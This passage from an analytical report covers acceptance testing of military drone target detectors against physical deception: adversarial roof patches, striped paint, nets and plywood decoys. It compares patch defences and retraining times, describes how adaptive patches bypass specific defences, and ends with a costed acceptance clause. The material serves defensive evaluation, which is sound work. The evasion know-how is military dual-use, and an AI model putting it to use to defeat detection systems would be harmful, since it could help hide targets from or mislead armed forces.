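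The army should count whole engagements, each running from when a truck enters a drone's view until the drone strikes or leaves. Hiding a truck succeeds if the system doesn't report it in time to act, and a decoy succeeds if the system reports it as a target. If one flight passes several vehicles, the army can count tracks, with one result for each vehicle.

Counting tracks also reveals failures that frame counts miss. Some software, like that in the Uber crash, discards an object's movement history whenever its label changes. A pattern that makes the label switch back and forth between "truck" and "building" could prevent such software from forming a stable track, even if the detector draws a box in every frame.

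### Simulation, scale models and full-size vehicles

Simulation is the cheapest way to cover many conditions. Shrestha and colleagues rendered vehicles from 108 combinations of height and angle, with the camera's position known exactly, and could show a treated and an untreated vehicle in otherwise identical pictures. No outdoor trial can match that level of control. But their pictures had no motion blur and showed only clear weather, and a simulated pattern is never printed. Simulation is therefore good for finding the conditions in which a deception is most likely to work, but it is poor evidence of how often the deception will work outdoors.

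Testing with scale models adds the effects of real ink, a real lens and real light. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a physical test would need roughly 100 pairs of photographs from a fixed set-up to distinguish a success rate of 12 percent from zero. Such a test might take two people a few days.

Their experience also suggests a way to check distance. They had planned to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but somebody had reassembled the frame wrongly, so they worked out the distance from the vehicle's known length and the lens data instead. The same check works outdoors. If a 6-metre truck seen from above spans 100 pixels, the ground sample distance is 6 centimetres, regardless of the drone's altimeter reading.

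Only a full-size trial can include haze, dust, engine heat, a moving camera and a crew that has to fit the deception and drive with it. It is also the only one of the three stages that measures unit cost properly, since a simulation can't show that a net takes twice as long to hang in the wind. Each full-size pass is expensive, so the army can use simulation to choose the conditions and scale models to eliminate patterns that stop working when printed. It should still test several patterns at full size, because the ranking can change between stages, as it did in Lou and colleagues' tests.

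### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes that a buyer can learn from. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was mainly about defences, but it also produced free tools for testing them. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences
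- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against detectors
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each representing a common approach to building a defence

DARPA (2021) explains that Armory draws its attacks from ART and its scenarios from the research organisation MITRE. This lets a red team start with working attacks instead of writing its own, which reduces design costs. But Armory runs in software, so it belongs to the simulation stage of a trial. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had handed GARD capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

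The other programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is much closer to a field trial. It is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the US military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's reason, given on the *SABER* web page, is that researchers have usually tested attacks under "relatively pristine control", so the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". Zhang and colleagues were less cautious in 2022, when they judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies.

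*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), describes two nine-month exercises, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each includes experiments after one, three, six and nine months. The red team can combine physical deception with hacking and electronic warfare. The main measures are the ground vehicle's average speed and how often the drone completes or fails its mission, so SABER measures the effect on whole missions rather than on individual frames.

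Some of the rules would suit any buyer's trial. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access to the system, from white-box to "hidden-box". Each event lasts at least seven days, and the organisers will also vary how conspicuous the attacks are. Research and computing costs count towards the red team's score, which Bastian defines as:

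R = 1 ÷ (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights add up to one. A higher R means an attack that is more damaging, quicker to produce or cheaper to produce.

Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, giving a P of 0.6, and that T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. If the red team later produces the same attack at a quarter of the cost, C falls to 0.1 and R rises to 2.5. This 25 percent improvement would exceed the 20 percent that Bastian sets for the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower. The formula is a sensible way to reward cheap attacks, but a buyer who adopts it should also publish P, T and C separately.

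For the drone, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. The formula should use the success rate under attack instead, because entering the failure rate as the system's performance would give a red team a lower score for doing more damage. The presentation also calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

DARPA awarded the main contracts in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one of $3.9 million for BAE Systems, and the procurement site BidPulsar lists one of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, both from February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly a thousand times the budget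 for one printed patch. Most of the money will probably pay for tools and exercises, so the total is a poor guide to what an individual attack would cost an enemy.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. It may never publish them in full, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. Other buyers can copy the method but should not wait for the results.

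### How a trial can mislead

A system may survive a trial only because the testers' attack was weak. Shrestha and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from such an attack. Their design software failed, with its loss rising instead of falling, and their first patch against one transformer-based segmentation model had a net success of only 0.2 percentage points. That result made this type of model look immune, but after they corrected the method, a new patch reached 5.6 points. The army should therefore ask to see how the loss changed during the design. It should also have the red team defeat a detector with known weaknesses outdoors, using a printed patch, before attacking the real one. Citing published attacks is no substitute for this test. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published attacks they tried, and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

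A useless patch can look effective on average because of results from a single camera position. In Shrestha and colleagues' photographs of die-cast vehicles, the decal lowered the detector's score by an average of 0.024, and the confidence interval just excluded zero. Almost all of the drop came from one of the seven camera positions, and without it the average drop was 0.003. A detector's supplier can also make an effective patch look useless by flying most passes at a height where no patch could work. Reporting the results separately for each distance and angle exposes both problems.

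Some results are labelled successes only because of the detection threshold chosen. In three examples that Shrestha and colleagues show of a patch defeating a detector, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49. These count as successes because the threshold was 0.5. At 0.4, the detector would have reported all three vehicles. The army should set the threshold at the value its operators will use and decide before the first flight how to score a wrong label or a box split in two. A satellite-navigation logger on each truck lets the scorers check whether a box belongs to that truck.

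The last risk is that, after the trial, the supplier retunes the model on the footage and delivers a version the army has not tested. The new model may well recognise the patches from the trial, but it may also miss more untreated trucks or still be fooled by a slightly different pattern. The army can record a digital fingerprint of the tested software and compare it with that of the delivered software. If they differ, it needs to repeat the passes with untreated trucks and try some deceptions it kept back from the first trial.

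## How retraining and patch defences change the cost

A field trial measures what it costs to deceive one version of a model, but developers replace versions for many reasons besides deception. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Project Maven, describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. An army moving its drones between two such places would have to retrain its models even if nobody was trying to fool them.

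A deception may survive a routine update of this kind, because a pattern can work across versions of a detector. In the *AdvSerial* tests, patches designed on YOLO-v5 fooled YOLO-v2 87 percent of the time. Retraining on pictures of the deception itself is a greater threat, and in RAND's radar simulation it removed almost all the effect of the corner reflectors. How long a computed pattern works therefore depends largely on how soon the defender notices it and adds pictures of it to the training data.

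### From the first sighting to an updated model

Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to the electronic warfare of the Second World War, in which each side benefited from quickly recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrawing it and fielding a replacement. They estimate that developing a fix for a deceived model takes days to weeks, sending out new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They call the time needed to notice the deception "highly variable".

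The US Navy's Project AMMO, which keeps mine-detection models up to date, suggests how quickly a military can now retrain and redeploy a model. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists the steps as monitoring the deployed model, bringing data back, retraining, adapting the model to its hardware, validating it and redeploying it. Domino Data Lab, the main contractor, says the project cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to underwater drones from 6 months to 6 days. The company has an interest in impressive figures, but Verdict reported in 2024 that the Defense Innovation Unit also described a drop from six months to a few days. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims a similar reduction for the Aegis naval combat system, from months to "days or even hours".

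Collecting examples can take longer than retraining. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to record enough examples of a new threat and then upgrades the stations remotely. Microphones record whatever flies past, but a drone has to find and film trucks that carry the new pattern.

Someone then has to label the pictures. A Ukrainian developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* says that labelling data, cleaning it and training are the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to the review of Manson's book. At one minute per image and $30 an hour, labelling them would cost $5,000 and take ten people about two days.

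Testing may take the longest. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency validates companies' vision models for accreditation. An update to an accredited model may take less time.

| Step | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the deception | Highly variable | Zhang and colleagues |
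| Collect examples | About a week, for sounds | CSIS |
| Retrain | 6 days, for mine detection | Domino Data Lab |
| Test | 90 days, for accreditation | ISS Tracker |
| Distribute | Hours | Zhang and colleagues |
| | 6 days, to underwater drones | Domino Data Lab |

The slower figures add up to 109 days from noticing the deception to fielding the new model, or 19 days without the 90-day test. These totals are rough because the figures come from different programmes and some steps may overlap.

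Retrained models also reach drones at different times. A drone in storage keeps its old model until somebody updates it. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, more than 100 firms train models on the country's battlefield data. If each firm updates its models on its own schedule, a pattern will stop working against some drones weeks before others.

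Building the ability to update quickly is expensive. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports one contract for Project AMMO, and Tom's Hardware describes a later Navy deal worth $100 million. But once the people and software are in place, one more update might cost only $12,000: $5,000 for labelling, $4,000 for a week of an engineer's time and $3,000 for two days of test flights. That is about the same as the $11,900 budgeted earlier for designing a printed patch. The defender's update works against every truck that carries the pattern, while the deceiver has to pay for a new design and refit each truck.

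### Noticing a missed truck

A false alarm leaves a record, because the detector draws a box that a reviewer may look at, and a strike drone may film the plywood wreckage of a decoy. If the detector misses a truck, there is no box to review, so somebody has to find the truck another way.

Ordinary misses make deception harder to notice. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying in 2025 that its Avengers system could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video. An analyst who finds that the system missed a truck therefore has no particular reason to suspect deception.

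Suppose drones film 1,000 trucks a day, of which 20 carry an inconspicuous computed pattern. The detector misses 30 percent of ordinary trucks and 65 percent of treated ones, and analysts recheck a random 2 percent of the video by eye:

treated trucks found among the misses = 20 × 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.26 a day

ordinary trucks found among the misses = 980 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 5.9 a day

The analysts would need about 19 days to see five missed trucks with the pattern, and by then they would have seen more than 110 ordinary misses. If the update takes another 19 days, the pattern stays effective for 38 days in all. Rechecking 4 percent of the video instead of 2 would shorten that period by 25 percent, compared with 8 percent for cutting retraining from six days to three.

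Defenders notice a conspicuous pattern much sooner. Photographs of the zebra-striped trucks were on social media within days, and RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes a Brave1 spokesperson as saying Ukraine is "continuously adapting" to new Russian camouflage. Software can also look for failures. Tom's Hardware reports that the Navy's new system will use several kinds of sensor, including sonar and cameras, to monitor detection models in the field. If the sonar detects an object that the camera's model missed, an analyst can check that one case instead of sampling hours of video.

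Defenders do not always notice a false alarm either. By its makers' account, the plywood howitzer Tolya drew at least 14 Lancets, so either the Russian crews did not realise what they were hitting or the information did not reach the next crew. On average, defenders probably take longer to notice hiding than faking, but a good replica can fool them for longer than a bad pattern can.

### Finding, masking and smoothing patches

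A defender can also add software that removes patches from an image before the detector processes it. This software does not need prior examples of a pattern, so it may work on the day a new patch appears.

The best comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine such defences on 11 detectors, using images of people with patches added by computer. The patch designers had full access to the detectors but did not account for the defences. The table gives average precision for detecting people, out of 100. Each defence's lowest result is for the detector and attack it handled worst.

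| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 77 | 56 |
| PAD | Patch outlines, using a large segmentation model | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on them | 76 | 47 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 72 | 30 |
| Adyolo | Patches, using a detector trained on them | 63 | 27 |
| SAC | Patch outlines, using a segmentation model | 61 | 21 |
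| Jedi | Areas with unusually disordered pixels | 59 | 19 |
| Zmask | Areas that overstimulate the detector | 57 | 6 |
| DIFFender | Areas unlike ordinary images | 56 | 12 |

Most of these defences mark the suspicious area and cover or repair it. The team found that filling it with black is usually enough. LGS instead smooths the area until the pattern loses its contrast. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like and so can help locate areas that do not fit.

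The gains are large, but a defence can also make detection worse. YOLOv7 resisted the patches best without a defence, scoring 65. Adding NutNet lowered its score to 64, and DIFFender lowered it to 57. When the team photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3 to 9 metres, PAD did worse than many other methods because it often mistook people for patches. A defence that mistook trucks for patches would hide them from the detector at no cost to the enemy.

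Some patch defences are too slow for live video. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, 900 times too long for video at 30 frames a second. NutNet takes about 0.07 seconds per image, so it can process about 14 frames a second on the test computer, but probably fewer on a small drone.

Masking also cannot restore what the patch covers. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a computed roof patch cut mean average precision from 56 to 6, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20. If masking the patch with a black square lowers the score as much as the random pattern did, even perfect masking would raise it only from 6 to 20, because the roof would still be covered. People in the benchmark still had visible heads and legs, but a drone's camera directly above a truck captures little except the roof and load area.

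For the same reason, masking does little against camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. Software that correctly marked and blacked out every painted surface would erase the truck from the image. Reporting the marked area as suspicious would work better, although the enemy could then cause false alarms by scattering printed sheets that cost $40 per square metre.

### Checking at several scales

Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each image, running models trained for different scales, and combining the results. A patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them, and disagreement between the models can trigger a human review. The suggestion fits their experience with a patch that failed when they shrank it slightly.

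However, they did not test the combined system. Many patch designers also now resize patches at random during design so that the patches work over a range of scales. Running three models takes roughly three times as much computing power as running one. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues recommend using a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale, which forces the deceiver to print a much larger and more expensive patch.

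They also tested a more drastic treatment, shuffling an image's pixels in a way an enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced their small classifier's accuracy by 20 percent, a loss few buyers would accept.

### Training on patched images

A developer can add correctly labelled images of patches to the training data, so that the detector learns to find a truck despite the patch. This defence can need the least computing power to run because it adds nothing to the software on the drone. But *IPG* (2025) explains that the model may resist only the patches it saw in training. Generating a fresh patch at every training step would help, but *IPG* describes this as impractical for detectors because a patch can appear in so many places.

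Zheng and colleagues measured how well such training carries over to new patches, though they retrained three of the patch-finding defences rather than the detectors. They trained on varied patches and held out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before and after | AdvTshirt, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 → 71 | 34 → 64 |
| Adyolo | 18 → 22 | 8 → 38 |
| NAPGuard | 52 → 73 | 50 → 71 |

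The team reports an average gain of 15 points in average precision over seven attacks. More than a fifth of that comes from SAC's large gain against AdvCloak, while Adyolo gained only four points against the same attack. Varied training data clearly helps, but the results are too uneven for a supplier to promise protection against an untested pattern.

### Attacks redesigned against the defence

A deceiver who knows about a defence can design a patch to defeat both the detector and the defence. Zheng and colleagues call such attacks adaptive and found that they substantially bypass existing defences. The attacks defeated the SAC defence easily, but PAD resisted them well.

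LGS may already be losing effectiveness, even against deceivers who don't try to evade it. It detects abrupt changes between pixels, which designers such as Du and colleagues penalise to make their patches easier to print and photograph. A patch made for outdoor use is therefore likely to be smoother than the ones LGS handles best.

Zmask and Jedi are harder to evade because they detect properties that make patches work, so suppressing those properties weakens the patch. But both performed poorly in the main comparison, so the deceiver may not need to evade them. PAD and DIFFender are hard to attack because PAD's large model and DIFFender's randomness make gradients difficult to calculate. That raises the design cost, but a deceiver might be able to estimate the gradients instead, or try many patterns and keep the best.

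Natural-looking patches, such as ones that resemble animals, also get past most defences. In a comparison of six defences, none raised the detectors' average precision by as much as 10 points against one such patch, GNAP. But GNAP was a weak attack even without a defence. Undefended detectors had an average precision of 73 against it, compared with 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous kinds of patch. A deceiver who switched to GNAP to evade a defence would give up most of the patch's effect.

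Adaptive attacks require knowledge of the defence, which a deceiver might get from captured software. The deceiver would then need to budget for at least a second round of patch design and testing. That round would cost $9,800, excluding the graphics card and the filming of the site, which are already paid for. A buyer should give the red team the defence's software as well as the detector's weights, because a trial without that software measures only how the defence performs until the enemy learns of it.

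### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat them on a given image, even if the attacker knows how they work. Many of them run the model on several copies of the image, each with a different part masked, using enough masks that at least one must cover the whole patch. They then use the model's answers on these copies to determine whether a patch could have changed the result.

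The number of masks follows from the sizes involved. Suppose an image is 416 pixels wide and high, the patch is at most 60 pixels wide, and the masks are 80 pixels wide. A mask can shift by 21 pixels at a time without leaving a gap that a patch could fit through:

positions along each side = (416 − 80) ÷ 21 + 1 = 17

masks = 17 × 17 = 289

At 10 milliseconds per masked copy, one image takes 2.9 seconds. Defending against two patches would require testing every pair of masks, which means 41,905 copies and about seven minutes per image. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the work by calculating an efficient set of masks, but its guarantee still requires a known patch size, and the paper leaves unknown sizes to future work.

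Some methods guarantee only an alarm, not a correct answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, explain that earlier versions could not certify an image the model had misclassified or whose masked copies received different labels. Their method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to such images. This matters for a military detector, which will often have low confidence about a distant truck even when nobody has altered the truck.

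Certified defences for detectors currently trade accuracy for a guarantee. Zheng and colleagues compared two of them with uncertified defences on images containing one patch. With YOLOv3, the certified ObjectSeeker scored 69, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, scored 87. The undefended detector scored 32. A guarantee for one small patch does not cover larger or additional patches, which the deceiver can choose to use, or a striped truck, a net or a decoy.

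### Teaching a detector to reject replicas

Because a good replica shares the real weapon's visible features, a model that learns to reject replicas may reject real weapons too. Suppose, as before, that an area contains 10 real guns and 40 replicas, and that a detector reports 90 percent of each, or 9 guns and 36 replicas. Retraining then makes it reject 80 percent of the replicas it used to report, along with 20 percent of the guns. It now reports 7.2 of each on average, so half of its reports are of real guns instead of one in five, but it misses almost two more guns.

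The builders can respond by changing whatever gives the replicas away, perhaps by adding sheet metal or fresher tracks. If the model then rejects only 30 percent of the replicas, it reports 25.2 of them alongside the 7.2 guns. Only 22 percent of its reports are correct, barely more than before the retraining, and it still misses the extra guns, so the army would do better to go back to the old model.

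Little public evidence shows how well real systems perform. CSIS writes that trained models can identify decoys by subtle distinctions that people miss, but it also names decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, and it gives no error rates for either statement. The Avengers team tests its models on separate images that include tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is good practice against camouflage, but it does not measure how often a model classifies a fake as real. No published test appears to report how many replicas a retrained detector rejects and how many real vehicles it misses.

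The training data can also be wrong. If a drone crew records a burning plywood replica as a destroyed howitzer and the footage goes into the next training set, the new model will learn to classify such replicas as real guns. The defender needs examples of confirmed fakes, from captured positions or close inspection of wreckage, and these are much harder to get than pictures of striped trucks.

### What a shorter working life costs the deceiver

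An update can make a design obsolete while the objects built from it stay usable, so the two need separate working lives:

total cost = design rounds × design cost + production rounds × objects × unit cost

The table applies this to three earlier examples, each with 40 objects in use for a year. At first, the enemy's updates force a new design every four months. Patches and film also wear out after four months, and the enemy destroys all the decoys every month.

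| Method | Design cost | Cost of 40 objects | Total for the year | Updates twice as often | Objects last half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patches | $11,900 | $4,400 | $48,900 | $97,800 (+100%) | $62,100 (+27%) |
| Decoys | $20,000 | $80,000 | $1,020,000 | $1,080,000 (+6%) | $1,980,000 (+94%) |
| Computed film | $27,880 | $115,200 | $429,000 | $858,000 (+100%) | $775,000 (+81%) |

Design makes up most of the cost of the patches, so more frequent updates raise the deceiver's costs far more than faster wear does. For the decoys, most of the cost is production. Even if every update defeated the old decoy design, doubling the number of updates would add only 6 percent to the cost, because the enemy was already destroying the decoys every month.

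The balance between design and unit cost is not enough to predict how more frequent updates affect the total. Unit costs dominate for the film, as they do for the decoys, yet the film's total doubles when updates come twice as often, because each new pattern means scrapping $115,200 worth of usable film. A crew that paints its pattern with a stencil loses less with each update, and a builder who can fix a plywood gun with a sheet of metal loses even less.

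## Using cost in the decision to accept a system

A field trial gives the buyer a list of deceptions, each with a cost and a success rate. To accept or reject the system, the buyer needs a rule that reduces the list to one or two figures.

### The cheapest deception that works

The opponent chooses the method, so the rule looks for the one that a sensible opponent would choose:

resistance = total cost of the cheapest deception that reaches the success level that matters

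Suppose a supplier adds software that raises the price of a working patch from $20,000 to $200,000, while nets that hide the same trucks cost $30,000. Resistance rises only to $30,000, because the opponent can switch to nets. Averaging the costs of the two methods would greatly overstate the improvement.

The buyer should calculate the cost of hiding a real target separately from the cost of faking one. The patch software does nothing against a plywood gun, so a system that resists patches well may still be cheap to fool with replicas. A change to the system can also raise one cost and lower the other. Adding two sensors to a camera made hiding more expensive and faking cheaper when the system accepted a detection from any one of the three.

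The success level depends on the system's job. Analysts who estimate an enemy's supplies from truck counts can tolerate missing 30 percent of the trucks if that share stays steady. A system that guards an ammunition depot must miss far fewer.

The trial result is an upper limit on the system's true resistance, because a trial covers only the methods that somebody thought of. A particular enemy may overlook the cheapest method for a while, but a buyer can hardly count on that.

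### Scoring attacks in points

Computer security has a scheme based on similar reasoning. The Common Criteria are an international framework for testing the security of IT products. Evaluators using the framework's manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), give each attack points for five factors and add them up to get its "attack potential". The table applies the scheme to three physical deceptions, with scores that are rough judgements.

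| Factor | Possible points | Plywood gun | Patch from a public model | Patch from captured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 1 | 10 | 34 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything more as Beyond High. A supplier claims one of five levels of resistance, and the product fails if a single attack below that level succeeds. This is the cheapest-deception rule, measured in points instead of money. In the manual's example, a product that claims the top level fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds. A detector that a plywood gun can fool would fail at all five levels, even if the only patch that worked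 against it scored 34.

Time, expertise and knowledge together correspond roughly to design cost. The window of opportunity includes the number of samples an attacker needs, so it fits the case of an enemy who collects crashed drones. Needing fewer than ten samples counts as easy, and needing a hundred or more counts as difficult. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, goes further by making access to samples a separate factor.

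The points barely reflect unit cost. Printed film for one truck and for 40 trucks would both score zero for equipment, although the second costs $115,200. A version of the scheme for smartcards reflects unit cost better, because it scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, time spent finding an attack earns at most 6 points, and time spent repeating it earns at most 10. An attack that is slow to repeat can therefore score higher than one that is slow to find. Film is similar in that fitting it costs more than designing it.

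### Spoofing tests for fingerprint and face readers

Tests of biometric readers are a closer parallel, since the attacker puts a physical object, such as a gelatin finger or a paper mask, in front of a sensor. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023(2024)* (2024), the US edition of the international standard, covers test methods, reporting and a classification of known attacks. It sets no pass mark, so laboratories and certification bodies add their own.

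The American laboratory iBeta sets a budget for attacks when it tests whether a biometric reader can tell a living person from a fake. In iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), Level 1 allows $30 of materials for each type of attack and Level 2 allows $300. No attack may succeed at Level 1, and at most 1 percent may succeed at Level 2. The stricter limit for the cheaper attacks makes sense, because more people can afford them. Each type of attack is attempted 150 times. If none of those attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below 2 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming the attempts are independent. They may not be, because they involve only ten people.

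FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, grades attacks by effort:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Example for a face reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photograph |
| B | Under a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or purpose-built | Silicone mask |

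The laboratory picks six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B, and tailors four of the Level B types to the product. It makes a new copy of each type for each of 15 people and presents each copy ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. At the lower certification level for login devices, a product may accept up to 22 of these (15 percent) for any type. At the higher level, it may accept up to 10 (7 percent). The limit applies to each type separately, so a product cannot make up for a weakness to photographs by doing well against masks.

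An army could adopt most of FIDO's approach. Making a new fake for each person prevents one unusually good fake from deciding the result, and the same applies to printed patches. FIDO also assumes that attackers know the product and can easily get one, because anyone can buy a phone. That assumption is also prudent for drones, since hundreds crash in enemy territory.

### What these categories leave out

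Distance matters much more for a detector than for a fingerprint reader, because a finger always touches the glass. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated could pass or fail the same limit depending on how high the drone flew. Weather can also change the result. Biometric laboratories vary the lighting, but they don't have to test whether a mask still works after a week of rain.

The Common Criteria use working life only to rule out attacks that take too long. If an attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the secret key every week, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible. A patch that takes a month to design would also be useless if the owner replaced the target model every two weeks with one that resisted the patch. But a patch that lasts five weeks can be given the same points as one that lasts a year, although the first costs far more to keep effective. FIDO requires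 laboratories to report how durable each fake was and how much effort it took to make, but neither affects the pass mark.

FIDO's biometric certification limits also cover only attempts to pass as someone else, although its definition of an attack includes trying not to be recognised. A military buyer needs limits for both kinds of attack.

### Thirty trucks for 90 days

In this example, an opposing unit wants to protect 30 trucks for 90 days from drones that use a detector. It considers roof patches, painted stripes, nets and replica trucks. Hiding matters to the drones' owner if the system fails to report a truck in 30 percent of engagements, and faking matters if replicas make up 30 percent of the system's target reports.

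The costs build on the assumptions of earlier sections:

- Each 2-metre patch costs $230 to print and fit and $60 to wipe clean, and the design costs $11,900.
- Stripes cost $240 per truck, plus $360 for washing.
- A net costs $900, plus $5,400 for putting it up and taking it down every day.
- A replica truck costs $1,000. Delivery, a convincing position, signs of activity and repairs bring this to $4,610.

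The replica's price is in line with Metinvest's figure for a howitzer. The other prices are planning assumptions.

| Method | Total cost | Success rate | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | $18,000 | 20% | Assumption |
| Roof patches | $20,600 | 6% | Simulation by Shrestha and colleagues |
| Nets | $189,000 | 42% | Assumption |
| 20 replicas | $92,200 | 31% of reports | Assumption |

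The patch figure is the best result against YOLOv8n, and it overstates the patch's effect because a drone usually gets more than one look. No published test measures how often stripes or nets make a detector miss a truck. The 42 percent for nets is based on the assumptions that a net hides a parked truck 70 percent of the time and that 60 percent of engagements involve parked trucks. The replica figures are based on the assumption that the system reports 60 percent of replicas and 90 percent of real trucks. Twenty replicas then produce 12 reports for every 27 reports of real trucks.

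Resistance to hiding is $189,000, because only the nets reach the required level. Resistance to faking is $92,200. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Resistance to hiding | Resistance to faking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $189,000 (nets) | $92,200 |
| Stripes succeed 35% of the time | $18,000 (stripes) | $92,200 |
| The trucks stay parked | $28,800 (nets) | $92,200 |
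| Patches succeed 69% of the time | $20,600 (patches) | $92,200 |
| A person rejects 70% of reported replicas | $189,000 (nets) | $299,650 |

The 69 percent figure is the simulated result for SegFormer-B0 from directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, so a drone that hovers low over its targets could move patches from last place to first. Adding a person more than triples the cost of faking, because the unit needs 65 replicas. It doesn't raise the cost of hiding, because the person sees only what the software reports.

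The success rate of the stripes is the most useful thing to measure, because a rate 10 percentage points higher would cut resistance to hiding by $171,000. Two days of flying would cost $3,000 and provide 80 passes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points if the passes were independent. Branches are also worth testing. They would cost $40,500 for 90 days, so if they hid 30 percent of the trucks, resistance to hiding would fall to that amount.

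The two resistance figures matter in different situations. If the enemy has more drones than targets, it can attack every truck it finds, so hiding trucks saves them, while replicas mostly use up drones. If drones are scarce, a drone that misses a hidden truck may attack another one instead, so replicas protect the unit better.

### A sample acceptance clause

A contract can turn the rule into a test by fixing the opponent's budget and limiting what the opponent may achieve with it. The tiers below are adapted from biometric testing, with the opponent's budget and knowledge of the model added. The budget per object covers making and fitting, but not upkeep.

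| Tier | Design budget | Budget per object | Time | Knowledge and skill | Pass required for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $1,000 | 1 week | Public information, no specialist | All systems |
| 2 | $15,000 | $1,000 | 1 month | Public models, one machine-learning engineer | Systems that select targets |
| 3 | $60,000 | $3,000 | 3 months | The model's weights and any defence software | None (results reported) |

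The clause itself could read:

1. The supplier shall deliver the same model, detection threshold and reporting rules that the army tested.
2. The tests shall cover ground sample distances of 3 to 12 centimetres, angles of 10 to 60 degrees from vertical, high and low sun, and at least one day of rain or haze. An independent red team shall choose the conditions for half of the engagements.
3. The system shall report an untreated vehicle in at least 54 of 60 engagements.
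4. At each tier, the red team shall try at least three ways of hiding vehicles and two kinds of decoy, with at least five separately made copies of each.
5. No method at a required tier shall hide a vehicle, or make the system report a decoy as a target, in more than 11 of 60 engagements. For hiding, only engagements in which the system reported the untreated vehicle on a comparison pass shall count.
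6. A hiding method shall not count against the system if a trained analyst watching the same video misses the vehicle at least as often.
7. The supplier shall pay for a retest after changing the model, threshold, sensor or reporting rules. The army shall pay for one if it moves the system to different terrain, if the enemy captures a copy, if someone demonstrates a cheaper deception, or after 12 months.

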